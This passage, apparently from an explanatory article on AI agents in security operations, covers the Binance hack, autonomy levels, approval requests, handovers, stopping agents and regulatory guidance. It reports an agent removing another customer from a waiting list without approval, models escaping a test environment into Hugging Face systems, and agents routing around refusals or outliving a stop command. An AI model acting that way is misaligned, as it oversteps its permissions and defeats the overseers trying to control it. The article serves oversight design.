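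The June response resembles an isolation that works as ordered but does not contain the threat. Binance removed the infected computer and the stolen credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and the engineer's colleagues did, and no technical measure could undo that. A note such as "device replaced, credentials changed" would have been accurate but would not have warned anyone that these people were now likely targets. It is not known what Binance's staff wrote or whether they took extra precautions.

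The later steps used authority that became unsafe after somebody had granted it. The AI tool and the token presumably had sensible uses while engineers controlled them. Once the attackers had the computers, a request from a recognised machine could come from them instead of the machine's owner. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reports no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers had instead submitted unauthorised withdrawals through a part of the system that already had access.

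Binance also said that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks earlier in the year. That is a good record, but it is weak evidence that Binance could stop an attack that arrives through its own tools. There is no evidence that the record made Binance's staff complacent.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element of the hack was its use of the victim's own AI, and that the other steps needed no AI. Segal adds that employees who suspect a fake job interview have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it reveals that they were looking for another job. The SOC would then lack threat context that no log contains. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance, and runs a company that sells protection against suspicious video calls, but the incentive to keep quiet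 is real. The suggested remedy, promising in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report, would take little effort.

The biggest gap in the public account is what the AI tool did. Binance called it "compromised" and has since rebuilt it and its access controls. The attackers might have given instructions to a language model, stolen credentials that the tool stored, or used it to send a malicious file that colleagues trusted. It is also unclear whether the tool could act on other people's computers without approval, or whether anything raised an alert in the nine days before the theft. Press coverage such as *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026) relies on the company's own account. Without more detail, other companies cannot tell whether narrower permissions, human approval or a better alert would have stopped the attack at that step.

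## What should be settled before an agent is allowed to act?

Before an agent may act on a network, somebody has to decide which actions it can take alone, which need approval, and how a person takes back control. Many proposals give the whole agent a single level on a scale of autonomy, which is too coarse because an agent that can safely disable an account may not be able to isolate a server safely.

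### Levels of autonomy

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. In a later version of the scale, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores people.

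Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that a system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under this model, an agent could search the logs for FIN-07 without asking anyone, but need approval to isolate the computer. Designers should choose each level first by its effect on people, including their workload and skills, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

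The model is more useful for describing a system than for predicting how people will perform with it. Jamieson and Skraaning found little predictive value in such models over twenty years of realistic simulator studies. Sheridan also came to doubt that dividing tasks between people and machines could become a science, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

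### Five levels for a SOC

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the automation levels used for self-driving cars to security work.

| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Analysts read logs and block addresses by hand |
| 1 | Advises | The agent scores alerts, and analysts decide |
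| 2 | Acts with approval | The agent prepares to isolate a critical server, then waits |
| 3 | Acts alone, with exceptions | The agent removes phishing emails and asks about unfamiliar attacks |
| 4 | Runs most of the work | The agent contains ransomware and starts the recovery, and analysts audit it |

The framework also has a formula for how much autonomy a task allows, with every quantity between 0 and 1:

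autonomy = 1 − (*a* × complexity + *b* × risk) × (1 − trust)

The weights *a* and *b* set how much complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of how well the agent explains itself, its past performance and its certainty. Human involvement is 1 minus autonomy.

The formula makes explicit that autonomy should depend on the task, but it gives some poor results. For the most complex and risky task possible, with both weights at 0.5, a trust score of 0.9 gives an autonomy score of 0.9, which is Level 4. Under the formula, a fully trusted agent needs no human involvement, however great the risk.

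An agent's trust score can also rise without any improvement in its decisions. If explanation, certainty and performance are weighted equally, an agent that explains itself perfectly, reports only 10% uncertainty and has a performance score of 0.5 gets a trust score of 0.8. Agents are often overconfident, so their own certainty is a bad reason to give them more authority.

The framework labels its trust thresholds "high", "medium" or "low" and doesn't give them numbers. Blocking a known malicious address requires high trust, sorting phishing emails with human review requires medium trust, and investigating a new exploit requires low trust because people do most of that work. A SOC would have to decide how to measure trust and where to set each threshold.

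Mohsin and colleagues tested the framework in simulated attacks on a port, using an assistant called CyberAlly that worked mostly at Level 2. They report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigations from three hours to one, and response times from eight hours to 90 minutes. They do not explain how they obtained the figures for work without the assistant. They also did not compare the levels or test the formula, so the results are weak evidence for the framework itself. Analysts had to reverse some of CyberAlly's blocks, which is a practical reason to settle how to undo an action before allowing it.

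### Four roles and a new job

In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues propose four roles for agents. An Assistant only advises, an Auto-Pilot runs scripted steps, a Companion reasons through difficult cases with the analyst, and an Operator acts by itself within limits. A SOC could use all four at once.

To match roles to work, one study sorted 29 SOC functions by the kind of thinking, attention and teamwork each requires. The easiest functions to automate are quick, undemanding tasks for one person, and very few of the 29 were of this kind.

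They then added a thirtieth function, "Agent Collaboration and Oversight". First-line analysts would review the actions that agents propose, more senior ones would adjust how agents respond, and the most senior would decide which agents exist and what limits they have. This is the most useful part of the proposal, because it makes supervision a job that needs staff and time. Without it, a SOC might count the hours an agent saves but ignore the hours people spend checking it. Yaich and colleagues have left prototypes and tests for future work, so nobody knows yet how much time supervision would take.

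### Authority for each action

In Mohsin and colleagues' example of Level 2, the software starts isolating ordinary computers when it detects malware, but waits for approval before isolating critical servers. An analyst could not tell from the level alone which computers the software may isolate without approval. A SOC can avoid this problem by granting authority for each action and type of target.

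| Action | Can the SOC reverse it? | Reach of a mistake | Cost of delay | Reasonable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | Nothing to restore, but it cannot undo a leak of what the agent read | Usually small, larger if the log holds private data | Slows every investigation | Act alone, within approved sources |
| Close an alert | Yes, but only if someone notices the mistake | One alert, or a whole attack | Usually low | Act alone for tested types of alert, with sample checks |
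| Disable an account | Usually within minutes | One person, or every program that uses the account | High if an intruder is using it | Act alone for ordinary accounts, up to a set number |
| Isolate a server | The connection yes, missed work perhaps not | Everyone who depends on the server | High during an active attack | Ask first, unless the owner has agreed to an exception |

Closing an alert is the easiest of these actions to underestimate. It changes nothing on the network and takes one click to reverse, but a wrong closure can go unnoticed for months.

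The earlier rule for acting without an answer shows why one agent needs several kinds of authority. Suppose the agent puts the chance of an attack at 30%. Disabling the clerk's account by mistake would cost $100, and leaving it open during an attack would cost $5,000, so disabling it at once is cheaper if the chance is above 2%. Isolating a payments server by mistake would cost $50,000, and waiting during an attack would cost $20,000, so isolating it at once is cheaper only if the chance is above 71%. The agent should therefore disable the account immediately but ask before isolating the server.

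Limits on how many times an agent may act also matter. An agent that is allowed to disable accounts could repeat the same error and disable 500 in a minute. A limit of three accounts an hour would contain the damage, though the agent would then need a person's help to respond to a real attack on many accounts.

The isolation tool should check these limits each time the agent tries to act. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six national agencies, warns that a system that checks permissions only at start-up may keep relying on an outdated "allow" decision. An intruder who takes over part of the system can then use permissions that should have ended.

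### An approval request for FIN-07

As in the earlier exchange, the contractor has denied using ngrok and the agent wants to isolate FIN-07. The asset database describes the computer as a payroll machine. Before asking, the agent checks its recent connections and finds that it also sends the company's supplier payments to the bank at 23:00 every night. The request could read:

| Item | Request sent at 22:05 on Thursday |
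|---|---|
| Action | Cut all network connections except the one to the isolation tool |
| Target | FIN-07, finance department. Prepares the payroll and sends supplier payments |
| Evidence | Ngrok started at 21:40 under the clerk's account. 40 megabytes have gone out. The contractor denied using ngrok. Each statement links to its record |
| Gaps | Nobody has reached the clerk. The payroll server sends no logs, so the intruder may already be there |
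| Expected disruption | Tonight's supplier payments will not go out. The payroll will be late if the isolation lasts past noon on Friday |
| Less disruptive option | Block the tunnelling service at the firewall. This leaves payments running, but an intruder may have another way in |
| How to undo it | Choose "release" in the isolation tool, which takes about two minutes. Finance must resend missed payments by hand |
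| Expiry | The request ends at 22:20. Approval covers one isolation, which lasts until a person ends it |
| If nobody answers | At 22:20, block the tunnelling service, leave FIN-07 connected and phone the SOC manager |

The discovery about payments changes who should approve the request. The analyst can judge the evidence of an attack, but the finance manager knows what a missed payment would cost. The SOC should find out in advance who can make that decision at ten in the evening.

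The request has an expiry time because the situation may change. If the bank transfer starts early, isolating the computer could interrupt it, so the agent should ask again. The isolation does not end automatically, because reconnecting an infected computer could restart the attack.

The SOC and the finance manager would have to agree beforehand on a compromise for what the agent does when nobody answers. Blocking one service causes little disruption if the agent is wrong, but it may not stop an intruder. For ransomware, which destroys more files every minute, they might reasonably choose isolation instead.

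The software should copy the action and target into the approval request from the command that will run, so that a language model cannot describe one computer and isolate another. The isolation tool should also reject any command that differs from the approved one.

### When approval becomes automatic

A careful request takes time to read, so a SOC can use only a few. Suppose an agent sends 200 requests in an eight-hour shift and two of them are wrong. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. An analyst who approved everything unread would be right 198 times and would probably conclude that reading them makes little difference.

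Approval requests also compete with analysts' other work. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Analysts may also ignore an approval request that looks like another alert.

In the CyberAlly exercises, analysts checked everything by hand at first and later intervened only when they thought it necessary. Mohsin and colleagues interpret this as earned trust in the assistant. They may be right, but analysts who had grown used to clicking "approve" would behave in much the same way. The researchers do not report how many requests analysts refused, or whether analysts caught wrong ones. A SOC could distinguish earned trust from habit by recording how long analysts spend on each request and planting a few requests that they should refuse.

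There are three main ways to reduce the number of interruptions:

- **Batching** puts similar requests into one decision, such as blocking 30 addresses from the same phishing campaign. It saves time if the evidence is the same for all of them. But one legitimate address is easy to miss among 29 malicious ones, so the list should put unusual cases first and let the analyst remove them.
- **A veto period** lets the agent act unless someone objects in time. It suits urgent actions that are easy to undo, but it treats an absent analyst as one who agrees.
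- **Pre-approved limits** let the agent act without asking, for example by disabling up to three ordinary accounts an hour. They cause no interruptions, but a badly chosen limit affects every later case until someone changes it.

The difference between a veto period and normal approval depends on how often people read the message in time. If an analyst reads 70% of messages in time and recognises 80% of wrong actions, a veto period stops 56% of wrong actions and lets 44% go ahead. An approval requirement lets only 14% go ahead, but it also delays 30% of the right actions. A veto period is therefore a poor choice for isolating a payments server at night, when fewer people are watching.

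Pre-approved limits are probably the best way to authorize frequent, reversible actions. If these limits covered 180 of the 200 requests, and 15 of the rest had a veto period, only five would need individual approval. At ten minutes per approval and two per veto notice, review would take 80 minutes, which leaves time to read those requests carefully.

The six agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they make the same mistakes, as the majority vote in ALERT-BENCH showed.

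### Handing control back

An agent may hand over a case because it has reached a limit, because an analyst has overruled it, or because the shift is ending. Whatever the reason, the person taking over needs to know what is still in effect.

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that accidents blamed on too much automation often come from too little feedback. The equipment works well in normal conditions, but people get into difficulty when a situation exceeds what it can handle. For example, an agent might keep blocking tunnelling addresses as an intruder opens new ones, while the analyst sees no sign of trouble until the agent runs out of options. A message such as "14 addresses blocked in the past hour, and new ones are still appearing" would give the analyst time to prepare.

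| Reason for the handover | What the agent should report |
|---|---|
| The agent stops | Why it stopped, its last completed action, commands still waiting to run, and the next decision with its deadline |
| An analyst overrules it | What it had already done, what it cannot undo, and how it understands the new instruction |
| The shift changes | Isolations and blocks in force, who approved them, when each permission ends, and what nobody has checked |

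After a refusal, the agent must not look for another route to the same result. An agent refused permission to isolate FIN-07 could achieve almost the same thing by switching off FIN-07's network port. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. A refusal should therefore cover the effect as well as the particular command, for example with the instruction "keep FIN-07 connected to the bank".

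An agent's temporary permissions should end at a shift change unless the incoming analyst accepts them. Otherwise, that analyst becomes responsible for an agent whose authority they may not know about.

A message that reads "stopped" does not prove that the agent has stopped. It may have started other agents, or left commands in a queue. A person can confirm it in four steps:

1. Withdraw the agent's credentials in every tool it can use, so that it cannot act even if it is still running.
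2. Stop any agents it started and cancel its waiting commands.
3. Check the tools' own logs, which the agent must not be able to edit, for actions after the stop.
4. Send a harmless command with the old credentials and confirm that the tool refuses it.

Stopping the agent leaves its earlier actions in place. FIN-07 would still be offline, and somebody would have to decide when to reconnect it.

The controls for stopping an agent should be on systems that the agent cannot reach, because a capable agent can get past a boundary its operators expected to hold. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models left their intended environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test, so an ordinary SOC agent may behave differently.

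### What the national agencies recommend

The six agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026. They come from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and their advice is not binding. Much of it supports granting authority by action. They recommend that organisations:

- classify each action by its likely impact and how easily they can reverse it
- have designers or operators, and never the agent, decide when an action needs approval
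- require a person's approval before high-impact actions
- give delegated permissions an expiry time and record who granted them
- increase an agent's independence in stages, and reduce it after failures

The agencies say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which is difficult to apply in a SOC. Security logs are often sensitive, and isolating a payments server is not low-risk, so following this advice strictly would rule out much of what security agents already do. The Australian Signals Directorate's July statement is more encouraging. It describes agents as a potentially powerful help to defenders and recommends starting with lower-risk uses.

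The agencies also want agents to stop and call a person when they are uncertain. This suits most office work but not a ransomware attack, so a SOC should choose a limited fallback in advance, as in the request for FIN-07.

For general principles, the agencies refer readers to two NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and the Zero Trust Architecture. NIST did not write either one specifically for agents. The Zero Trust Architecture is more useful here, because "zero trust" means checking each request for access even when it comes from inside the network. That principle supports checking an agent's authority at every action, but it does not settle which actions need a person involved.

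### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. The article does not require approval for every action, so a SOC agent that acted alone could meet these requirements if people could follow its work, overrule it and stop it.

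Most SOC agents probably fall outside the article's scope. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include safety components of critical infrastructure. Under Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. An agent with a wider purpose might still be high-risk, for example if the employer also used it to evaluate employees' behaviour at work.

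The article does not apply yet. High-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new start date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and employment (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).
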